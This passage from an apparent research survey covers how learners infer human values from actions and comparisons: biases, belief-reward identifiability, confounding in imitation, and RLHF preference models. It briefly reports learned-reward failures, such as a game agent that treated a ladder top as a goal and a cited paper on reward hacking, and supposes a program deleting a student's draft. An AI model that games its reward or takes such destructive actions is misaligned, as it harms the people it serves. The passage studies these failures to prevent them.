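| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 9% | 79% | 86% |
| Noisy and naive about temptation | 48% | 99% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 types | 72% | 90% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped somewhat, but that the neural network's inaccuracy far outweighed this benefit. They recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. The results for noiseless choices support their conclusion, because the exact planner did better there even when it was wrong about people's biases. It failed badly when choices were noisy, which is why its average is the lowest. An exact planner that allowed for noise would presumably have done much better.

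They also tried adjusting the planner and the rewards together without the rational start. On average, the inferred rewards achieved only 3% of the best possible result, so this version had learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the rational start.

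### Do beliefs and biases carry over?

Both methods assume that people bring the same beliefs or biases to the new task. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the beliefs don't change during the observations, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practiced with a system somewhat but still finds it hard to control. Shah and colleagues call their assumption that biases stay the same across tasks "very strong". They think people probably plan the same way for variations of one task but have different biases in different tasks, because people use rules of thumb suited to each.

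The Lunar Lander study gives some evidence that beliefs carry over within one game. The program that helped each player used beliefs inferred from earlier players, and the beliefs later inferred from that player's unassisted rounds were the same. But only the position of the flags changed in the game.

Using known goals to learn a person's biases is harder in practice, because the tasks with the clearest goals are often the least like the ones where we want to learn what people value. An experimenter can tell someone to land a spacecraft or find an exit, but can't assign them a goal for their career. Someone who misjudges a spacecraft's thrusters may judge job offers well. If the learner wrongly assumes the same bias affects both, it will infer the wrong job preferences.

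Researchers can partly test the assumption that a person's biases carry over between tasks by using two different tasks with known goals. They can infer the person's beliefs or biases from one task and check whether these predict the person's choices in the other. If they do, it is more plausible that the same biases apply in a third task where the goal is unknown, especially if that task resembles the first two.

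### Models of reasoning with a few free parameters

Another approach is to specify a model of how people reason and estimate only a few numbers in it from data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. In its model, a reward *d* steps away keeps 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. This rule, called *hyperbolic discounting*, can reverse a preference as time passes. If *k* = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

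A naive planner walking to lunch sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. The learner starts by giving equal weight to many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights according to how well each combination predicts the walk.

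In one example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the longer route. A learner that ignores temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the visit to the café as noise. The learner that Evans and colleagues built gives a 59% chance that the person prefers the café. This figure rises if the researcher assumes, before seeing any walks, that very noisy choices are less likely.

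The person may also have taken the longer route hoping to get noodles at a shop along the way, not knowing it was closed. Unless the learner knows what the person believed, it has to keep both explanations.

Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value of each meal as the person's preference, so in their model a naive planner who eats doughnuts has given in to temptation. But the person could have really wanted doughnuts on reaching the shop, in which case the earlier plan was the mistake.

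A learner can also go wrong by assuming the wrong kind of bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. A learner that allows only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a program acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

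### Inverse rational control

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, developed a similar method to help neuroscientists understand animals. They assume that an animal makes good decisions given its own, possibly wrong, understanding of a task. Their example is a foraging task with two boxes, in which food appears and disappears at random. The colour of each box is an unreliable clue to whether it contains food. The animal decides when to travel between the boxes, when to press a button to open one, and when to rest.

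An animal may open a box often because it thinks food returns quickly or because it doesn't mind pressing the button. The model restricts both explanations, which makes it possible to tell them apart. In the model, the animal dislikes pressing the button equally each time, whereas its estimate of the chance of food drops to zero whenever it opens a box, then changes with time and the colours it sees.

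Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal with several false beliefs. For example, food appeared in the two boxes at rates of 0.15 and 0.10 per step, but the animal thought the rates were 0.20 and 0.15. The method recovered its beliefs and its costs. It had only about ten numbers to estimate, because Wu and colleagues assumed that the animal understood how the task worked and was wrong only about quantities such as these rates. They also fixed the value of food at 1. A real animal might misunderstand the task itself, for instance by thinking that its visits make food appear. The method would then give wrong estimates of the animal's beliefs about the rates or of its costs.

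### Why a known bias can help

People's biases sometimes reveal preferences that their behaviour would not show if they reasoned perfectly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from simulated driving. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges safely between two cars however much they value speed. A short-sighted driver who values speed highly tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who values it less merges. If the learner knows that the driver is short-sighted, it can tell from the manoeuvre how much they value speed.

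Chan and colleagues measured this effect with four possible reward functions. Drivers' behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the right one when they planned three steps ahead, and almost none when they planned seven steps ahead. They also proved that in some tasks, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while the behaviour of a softmax chooser reveals it completely.

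They also tested eight biases in 20 random worlds. With enough data, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. But biases could also make behaviour less informative, particularly when they were extreme.

The learner benefits only if it models the bias correctly. When it treated biased people as rational but noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had never watched them. The model didn't have to be perfect, though. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed only noise.

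All the people in this study were simulated too. Chan and colleagues explain that to test a method on real people, researchers would need to know those people's true reward functions. They would have to infer these from what the people did or said, which requires assumptions about the same biases.

### Comparing models with human observers

Nobody has a list of people's true motives, so researchers often test a model by comparing its inferences with those of human observers. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a hungry student choosing between food trucks. In one, the student can see a Korean truck but walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and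 had thought the Mexican truck would be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared.

The model of Baker and colleagues reaches the same conclusion by scoring many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs on how well each explains the route. It can do this because it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the student knows how walking works, sees everything in his line of sight and updates his beliefs correctly. It also assumes that each step counts against a route by the same small amount, that he otherwise cares only about which truck he eats at, and that he is unsure only about what is in the far parking space.

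Sixteen people rated the student's tastes and beliefs in 73 animations. In a second experiment, 176 people knew a customer's tastes and used his route to judge where three hidden food carts were. The table shows how closely the average ratings correlated with the full model and with three simpler ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Model | Tastes | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
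|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model matched people's ratings best overall, which suggests that people consider tastes, beliefs and effort together. A formula based only on movement towards each truck matched their belief ratings almost as well, but it needed ten fitted weights and did worse on tastes.

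Evans and colleagues compared their model with people in the same way. After seeing the two visits to the doughnut shop and the one to the café, 54% of 50 people said that the walker preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. The two figures also measure different things, a share of people and the model's degree of confidence. People's written explanations provide better support because they mentioned false beliefs, ordinary preferences and temptation, which were also among the model's explanations.

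These comparisons can't show whether the inferred motives are true, because the student was a triangle on a screen, following routes the researchers had designed, and had no real tastes in food. A high correlation shows that the model and the observers make similar assumptions about how tastes and beliefs lead to action. If people generally assume that others are more rational than they are, a model that makes the same error will match their judgments even more closely.

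Baker and colleagues think people may plan efficiently when they walk towards food, so observers who assume rationality are often right. But observers may make the same assumption in situations where people plan badly. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when a person's behaviour doesn't fit the model, because the analysis left out five animations that were inconsistent with the assumption of rationality. Evans and colleagues therefore list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for future work.

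### Using language models to predict what people would do

Writing a model of human reasoning by hand is practical for a simple task like choosing among a few food trucks, but much harder for everyday life. Some recent programs instead use a language model to predict what a person would do. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds something with a person whose target it can't see. A language model predicts the person's actions for each possible target, and a second step compares these predictions with what the person did. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) presents a method that uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is given a goal and a belief, then selects the goal and belief that best predict the whole sequence of actions.

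Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, tested an earlier program of this kind on 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated home. Each question had two possible answers:

| | All questions | True beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Language model inside a Bayesian method | 77% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4V alone | 44% | 94% | 13% |

GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, tended to answer as if people knew where everything was. The Bayesian method did much better on false beliefs because it calculated how likely each action would be if the person held those beliefs. These scores are for models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

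The questions also avoided much of the difficulty of separating goals from beliefs, because a question about a belief typically stated the goal. For example, one asked what Elizabeth thinks is in the fridge if she is looking for wine. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, asked about both, using puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems. Their model's conclusions correlated with those of 100 people at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. But the model assumed that the player knew where all the keys were, so it could not have detected a false belief.

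All these programs use predicted actions in place of the planner. Jin and colleagues trained their language model on simulated people whose goals and beliefs came from the simulator, so it learned how the simulator connects goals to actions. A model trained on ordinary writing would instead learn from the motives writers attribute to themselves and others. If writers tend to describe a habit as a preference, the program may do the same.

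Jin and colleagues also tested their program on three real people, who moved a figure around two new apartments, and report that it worked there too. The researchers had told the three people what to look for, so they could check the program's answers about goals without relying on observers' opinions.

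## What changing the environment or the person's information can separate

A learner that can't separate a person's values from their beliefs by watching may be able to do so by changing the person's environment or the information they have. In causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, deliberately changing one possible cause is called an *intervention*. For example, if a lamp won't light, watching it longer won't show whether the bulb or the socket is broken, but trying a new bulb will.

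### Changing the environment

New environments can remove what Amin and Singh call experimental ambiguity, but not representational ambiguity, such as the choice of units. Representational ambiguity is harmless because it never affects a decision.

In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* that lies on one of the shortest routes. Its behavior in a maze with different walls shows that it values *y* too. In another maze, it goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11, which gives a rough idea of how much it values *y* compared with *x*.

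A learner that can impose any dynamics can measure every reward by running two searches. It first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between staying and moving to another state. Then, in each remaining state, it offers a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads permanently to either the worst state or the best. The odds at which the agent switches show where the state's reward lies between those extremes. Each new environment in the second search halves the uncertainty about every remaining state at once. For 10 states, about 18 environments in total would locate each reward to within a thousandth of the range.

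Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also tried a 10-by-10 grid in which the learner could only place walls. One square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. When the learner watched the agent in only one maze, even its best estimate was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

A person's environment may also change without the learner's help. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) imagine a program that helps someone through a working day of getting coffee, driving and dealing with colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but the person brings the same background values to all of them. The program proposes what to do, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour whenever the proposal is bad enough. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is limited, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. An adversary could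 set the same task every day, so the program may never identify the person's values, but it would then need only one demonstration to do that task well.

### When two environments are enough

If the person is a perfect maximiser, the learner has to narrow down each reward step by step. A softmax chooser's choices also show how much better one option is than another, so two environments can be enough.

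Suppose the tenant with the heater knows that pushing the lever up gives a 90% chance of a warm room and pushing it down a 10% chance. As before, they push up 73% of the time, whatever the temperature. Let *w* be how much more they value an hour in a warm room than in a cold one, and *k* how much more they like pushing up than pushing down. With a discount factor of 0.5, the log-odds of pushing up are

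*k* + 0.4*w* = 1

An electrician then rewires the heater so that pushing the lever up makes it colder, and tells the tenant. The log-odds of pushing up become *k* − 0.4*w*. If the tenant now pushes up 27% of the time, the log-odds are −1, so *w* = 2.5 and *k* = 0, and the tenant likes warmth. If they still push up 73% of the time, the log-odds are still 1, so *w* = 0 and *k* = 1, and they just like pushing the lever up.

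Cao and colleagues give the general condition. A wrong reward fits the behaviour in one environment if it differs from the true reward by potential shaping under that environment's dynamics. To fit the behaviour in both, the difference must be a shaping under both. This requires two potentials, *h* and *g*, with

h(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) = g(s) − γ′ Σ T′(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

for every state and action, where T′ and γ′ are the dynamics and discount factor in the second environment. If this can happen only when at least one of the potentials is constant, the two environments determine the reward up to an added constant. The heater passes this test. Comparing the two actions shows that *h* and *g* must differ between warm and cold by opposite amounts, while comparing the two rooms shows that they must differ by the same amount, so neither can differ at all.

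Comparing behaviour in two environments can also show that the model is wrong. If the tenant changed their behaviour after the rewiring only when the room was warm, no fixed reward would fit what they did before and after.

The environments must differ enough to give a precise estimate of *w*. If the electrician had reduced the 90% chance only to 88%, the log-odds would have changed by 0.01*w*, and an error of 0.01 in measuring that change would put *w* off by 1. After the full rewiring, the same error puts *w* off by about 0.01.

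Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation a learner can do before watching anyone. The learner puts the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in one matrix. With *n* states, the two environments are enough exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the heater, which has two states, that rank is 3. In a grid of 100 cells, reducing the share of moves that went astray from 40% to 20% was enough.

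No number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. A love of sunny days adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid with random wind and found that demonstrations from four demonstrators, each facing a different wind pattern, didn't identify the reward but were enough to work out the best policy under other wind patterns. Not knowing this preference matters only when an action can change the weather someone experiences, as when a program chooses their holiday destination.

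### Choosing which environments to use

If demonstrations are hard to collect, a learner should pick the environments that will teach it most. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with two phases. The learner first cycles through the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are most uncertain.

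They measure success by the *shortfall*, which is how far a policy planned with the inferred reward falls below the best possible. They prove that, after the first phase, the worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside the set, parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals may add an error that more demonstrations can't reduce.

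Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated demonstrators in small random worlds. The learner had 10 environments and saw 100 demonstrations. This table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments:

| How the learner chose | Environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
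| Cycling first, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Using several environments mattered more than choosing them well, except when some were nearly redundant. The version that skipped the first phase did best, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. In a set of 100 mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

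### Does the demonstrator know the new environment?

All these results assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of every environment the learner picks. In Villin and colleagues' model, the demonstrator immediately follows the best policy for whatever dynamics the learner chooses.

Suppose the electrician rewires the heater without telling the tenant who likes warmth. The tenant keeps pushing the lever up 73% of the time, at least for a while. The learner calculates that *w* = 0 and *k* = 1, and concludes that the tenant doesn't care about warmth and enjoys pushing the lever up. Before the rewiring, the learner had a range of possible rewards that included the right one, but the second environment has narrowed that range to a single wrong one.

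If the learner doesn't know what people believe about each environment, adding environments can add more unknowns than data. In the world with 10 states and 3 actions, each new environment supplies another 20 numbers from the person's policy but may add 270 unknown beliefs. The learner can let people practise until their behaviour settles, though settled behaviour doesn't prove that they have understood the dynamics. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. This helps when mistakes are small, but the extra error is large for someone who has the lever backwards.

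### Telling people the true odds

The learner can instead leave the environment alone and change what people know about it. Return to the three people at the two doors, who all go left 73% of the time, and tell each of them that the chance of cake is 0.9 on the left and 0.4 on the right. If they believe it, the log-odds of going left become 0.5*u*, where *u* is the value of cake to them:

| | Value of cake | Believed advantage of left, before | Goes left before | Goes left after |
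|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident cake-lover | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Keen cake-lover | 5 | 0.2 | 73% | 92% |
| Mistaken cake-hater | −2 | −0.5 | 73% | 27% |

The three explanations now predict different behaviour. Once the learner knows *u*, it can also work out how much each person originally thought the doors differed, by dividing the original log-odds of 1 by *u*. Similarly, Mr Smith's choice of contract after seeing the hospital's figures would show whether money would be worth less to him after his wife's death.

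The method depends on people believing the announcement. If the cake-hater ignores it, they keep going left 73% of the time, and the learner takes them for the confident cake-lover. If they move halfway from their old opinion to the new one, they see no difference between the doors and go left half the time, and the learner concludes that they don't care about cake. One check is to make the chances equal and announce it. Anyone who believes this and cares only about cake will pick each door half the time. But someone who picks one door more often might distrust the announcement or might simply prefer that door.

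Telling people the odds separates their values from their beliefs only if the learner already knows how people turn beliefs into choices, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The mirror-image cake-hater, who knows the true odds and favours the worse option, still goes left 73% of the time after the announcement, exactly like the confident cake-lover. The other two people also have mirror images, who start with the same mistaken beliefs about the doors and change their behaviour in the same way when they hear the truth.

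### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

People often act on information that the learner doesn't have. Suppose that each day there is cake behind exactly one of the two doors, equally often behind each, and a visitor can smell which. Cake is worth 2.2 to the visitor, so by the softmax rule they open the door with cake 90% of the time. A learner that can't smell the cake records that the visitor opens each door half the time and finds cake on 90% of visits, whichever door they open.

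If the learner takes these frequencies as the dynamics, it will infer that both doors nearly always hide cake. It then can't tell how much the visitor values cake, because anyone would choose at random between two equally good doors, however much they valued cake. A program that copies the visitor by opening each door half the time finds cake on only 50% of visits. The location of the cake is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both the choice and the outcome. Counting outcomes reliably reveals the true dynamics only when there are no confounders.

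*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film traffic from above, recording the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version, the drivers always succeed, while a program that takes each action exactly as often as they do in each visible situation succeeds half the time.

They also prove a condition under which copying works. The learner needs a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The learner deletes the arrows leaving the action, then looks for a set of observable variables that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, a program that copies how the demonstrator's actions depend on those variables will do as well as the demonstrator. If not, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, although the recorded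 frequencies sometimes make it possible. In the tail light example, the path between the action and the outcome that runs through the light stays open because the drone can't see the light.

A program that imitates people can do worse when it uses more of the visible information. In another driving example, a program that used only the speed of the car in front nearly matched the drivers' results, while one that also used the braking of a car to the left did much worse. The braking depended on the weather, which also affected the results.

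A program that passes this test does as well as the drivers by the drivers' own standards, but it doesn't identify those standards. Inferring a reward doesn't avoid the confounding either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the front car's deceleration, hidden from the learner, affects both what a driver does and the distance between the cars. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the recorded outcomes to predict how well its own policy would perform, so its predictions can be wrong.

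Some newer methods apply these ideas to harder tasks. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot in a maze where wind disturbs both the robot and its compass. Ordinary imitators learned to turn when the compass pointed a certain way, and hit walls when the wind changed. The paper's two new methods left out the compass and averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across this and similar tasks, while the ordinary imitators almost always failed. An earlier method also left out the compass, but because small errors built up over long runs, it reached 71% of the expert's success rate in a large maze and only 31% with a simulated humanoid. The researchers designed the confounding themselves and supplied the causal structure. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine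 Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) also allow for noise that neither the expert nor the learner can see, and use earlier parts of the record to separate its influence from the expert's decisions.

### When the learner mistakes an effect for a cause

A learner that sees everything the demonstrator sees can also go wrong, because it may misidentify what the demonstrator is reacting to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program that sees the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions well but drives badly, because when the program is driving, the light doesn't come on until it brakes. A program that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

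Published results on simulated driving show the same pattern. A program that was also given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that wasn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to train a policy for each possible set of causes and then intervene to find out which is right. The program can ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. In principle, it could switch the light on and see whether the driver brakes. It can instead try out the policies and compare the rewards they earn, but not if the rewards are what it is trying to discover. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs neither the expert's answers nor the rewards. It varies the state in which a task starts and hides the observations that turn out to be misleading. The method worked on two simple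 simulated tasks.

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or repeated questions to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

### When people's aims affect what they are asked about

Confounding also affects programs that learn rewards from people's choices between two responses by a language model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the people who judge the responses often wrote the prompts too. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialised questions and to prefer detailed, technical answers. A learner trained only on the questions and the preferred answers may predict that everyone who asks a specialised question prefers detailed, technical answers.

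Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this using a well-known set of comparisons in which some people asked a model for assistance and judged how helpful it was, while others tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and judged how harmless it was. They trained three reward models, told them which aim each person had, and tested them on combinations missing from the data, such as someone who cares about helpfulness judging a response to a provocation. All three were right just under 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved when the training data included some of these combinations, and improved further when the reward model also had to represent each response in a way that didn't reveal the person's aim.

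Outside such experiments, people's aims are usually hidden from the learner. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend assigning prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people, or deliberately varying particular features of the responses, instead of recording whatever comparisons users happen to make. Random assignment breaks the link between what people want and which prompts and responses they judge. People with different aims will still disagree about the same response, so researchers also have to ask people about their aims, or the learner has to infer them from other information.

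## Learning from ratings and comparisons instead of actions

A learner that watches people act has to guess what they expected to happen. If it instead shows them what happened and asks which outcome they prefer, their expectations may stop mattering. Suppose the three people at the doors watch two films. In one, a visitor opens a door and finds cake, and in the other the visitor finds nothing. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of preferring the film with cake are *u*, the value of cake. The confident cake-lover prefers it 88% of the time, the keen cake-lover 99% and the cake-hater 12%. Their opinions about the doors don't affect these percentages, so the learner can tell all three people apart.

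Developers often train robots and chatbots on such comparisons, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. But a film usually ends before everything that matters has happened. If a film of a chess game ends after 20 moves, a judge who wants White to win has to guess how the game will continue, so the judge's beliefs affect the comparison again.

### Three models of a comparison

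Suppose a clip starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T. Researchers have proposed three ways in which a judge might score it. In each, the log-odds of preferring one clip to another are the difference between their scores:

| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ R(s, a) |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ R(s, a) + V(s_T) |

Partial return, the most common model, sums only the rewards at the steps shown in the clip. Cumulative advantage sums how far each action in the clip falls short of the best one available. Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the reward the judge expects after the clip ends.

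*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes modelling preferences with *regret*, the negative of cumulative advantage. It compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends with the car about to crash, and in the second the car escapes with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because nothing bad has happened in it, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

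*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses a grid with treasure to show how false beliefs affect these models. A smaller version, with invented numbers, has one row of seven cells. The treasure is in cell 7 and is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the robot starts in cell 2. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4. One judge knows that there is a wall to the left of cell 1. Another thinks the row wraps around, so that a step left from cell 1 leads to the treasure.

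| | Partial return of A | Partial return of B | Bootstrapped return of A | Bootstrapped return of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the wall | −1 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| Thinks the row wraps round | −1 | −2 | 8 | 5 |

Under partial return, both judges favour A because its total reward is higher. Under bootstrapped return, the first judge favours B and the second favours A. Cumulative advantage gives the same predictions as bootstrapped return here. If a judge correctly foresees the result of each step in a clip, cumulative advantage equals bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. Both clips start in cell 2, so for each judge the value subtracted is the same for both clips.

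A learner that uses cumulative advantage infers how good the second judge thinks each move is, then looks for a reward that would justify those opinions. Its model of the world includes the wall, and it assumes that the judge knows about the wall too. The judge approves of moving left from cell 1, so the learner concludes that the judge wants the robot to push against the wall. A robot that acts on this conclusion will walk to the wall and keep pushing.

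A learner that watches actions can make the same mistake. Under the softmax rule, a judge's advantages contain the same information as their policy, so learning from either leaves the same trade-off between rewards and beliefs.

A learner that uses bootstrapped return can test whether the judge values cell 1 for its own sake by showing them two clips that both end in cell 3. In one, the robot goes straight there from cell 2. In the other, it visits cell 1 first, which takes two extra steps. The judge expects the same future after both clips, so V(3) cancels, and the judge prefers the direct route by 2. They dislike an equally long detour through cell 4 just as much, so they don't value cell 1 in itself. They must have preferred clip A because of what they expected to happen next.

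### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general if the judge satisfies two axioms:

- Some reward function represents the judge's preferences between endless futures, including gambles over them. The judge prefers the future with the higher expected total reward in the long run.
- The judge has one picture of how things will continue, consisting of a policy and dynamics. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that starts with that clip and continues according to the picture. In this picture, the share of time spent in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where the future starts.

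The *Alignment Theorem* has two parts. First, some reward function and value function, combined as a bootstrapped return, fit the judge's preferences between clips. Second, in any pair that fits, the reward function correctly ranks endless futures. The reward is unique except for its unit and an added constant, neither of which affects the ranking. The theorem holds even if the judge's picture of the future is wrong.

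Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward is unique by comparing clips that end in the same state, so that the value function cancels. Suppose a judge is indifferent between 100 repetitions of some event and a mixture of 60 of the best event and 40 of the worst. The event's reward is then 60% of the way from the worst to the best. Once the learner knows the rewards, it can infer what the judge expects to happen after a clip from comparisons of clips that end in different states.

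The learner can't do this with actions because it can't change what happens after an action while keeping the person's expectations the same. With clips, it can choose what happens in each one and where it ends.

The proof also uses clips that could never happen, such as a robot jumping between distant cells. Savage's theorem has a similar problem with impossible acts. If the world is deterministic and the learner shows only possible clips that start in the same state, it can't rule out potential shaping, because adding *h*(s′) − *h*(s) to each reward and subtracting *h* from the value function changes both clips' scores by the same amount. This shaping depends on the moves shown in the clips rather than the moves the judge believes in, so it doesn't change which policy is best in the real world.

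Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated judges and a 5-by-5 grid. Both judges wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one thought the grid wrapped round and so valued all the corners highly. The judges compared random three-state clips. The learner recovered the shared reward from either judge's choices to within about 0.1, on a 0-to-1 scale, after roughly 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per cell. It learned more slowly when the judge's expectations about the future had more influence on their choices, and faster when the clips ended in the same state.

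The simulated judges followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the experiment shows that the method can work with a realistic kind of clip, but not that people judge clips this way.

### Do people judge clips this way?

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens if the learner is wrong about how people compare clips. This table shows whether it recovers a suitable reward from unlimited comparisons, if it knows the true dynamics:

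| How the judge compares clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails for judges who use cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. Such judges may be common. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), cumulative advantage models people's preferences better than partial return does. That doesn't settle whether cumulative advantage is also a better model than bootstrapped return, which also gives the higher score to the car that escapes with a scrape.

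Comparing clips that start from different positions could help to decide between cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return as models of people's choices. Suppose one clip shows a chess player defending a lost position perfectly, and another shows a player wasting most of a winning lead but staying ahead. Cumulative advantage favours the first clip and bootstrapped return the second. People might choose the first if asked who played better and the second if asked which position they would rather have. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments on bringing people's choices closer to a chosen model, for example by training people or changing the question.

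Another option is to show complete runs instead of short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the models agree about full runs that start and end in the same states, if the world is deterministic. But it is harder to tell which part of a long run the judge liked. The agreement also depends on the judge understanding each move. A judge who uses cumulative advantage and believes in wrapping will approve of a push against the wall even when the clip shows the robot staying in place.

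There is evidence that people do consider what would happen after a clip ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a program that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward inferred from human feedback. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top. The learned reward had made the top of the ladder valuable in itself, although it was useful only for reaching the key. They prove that a learner that assumes partial return can recover the value function and treat it as the reward. This happens if judges use bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states.

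All of these models still need an assumption about how people reason, because a judge, like the cake-lover, can have a mirror image who makes the same choices.

### Does the judge have one picture of the future?

The second axiom requires every comparison to be based on the same expectations about the future. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether a video could change people's judgements by changing what they expected. One group watched a self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

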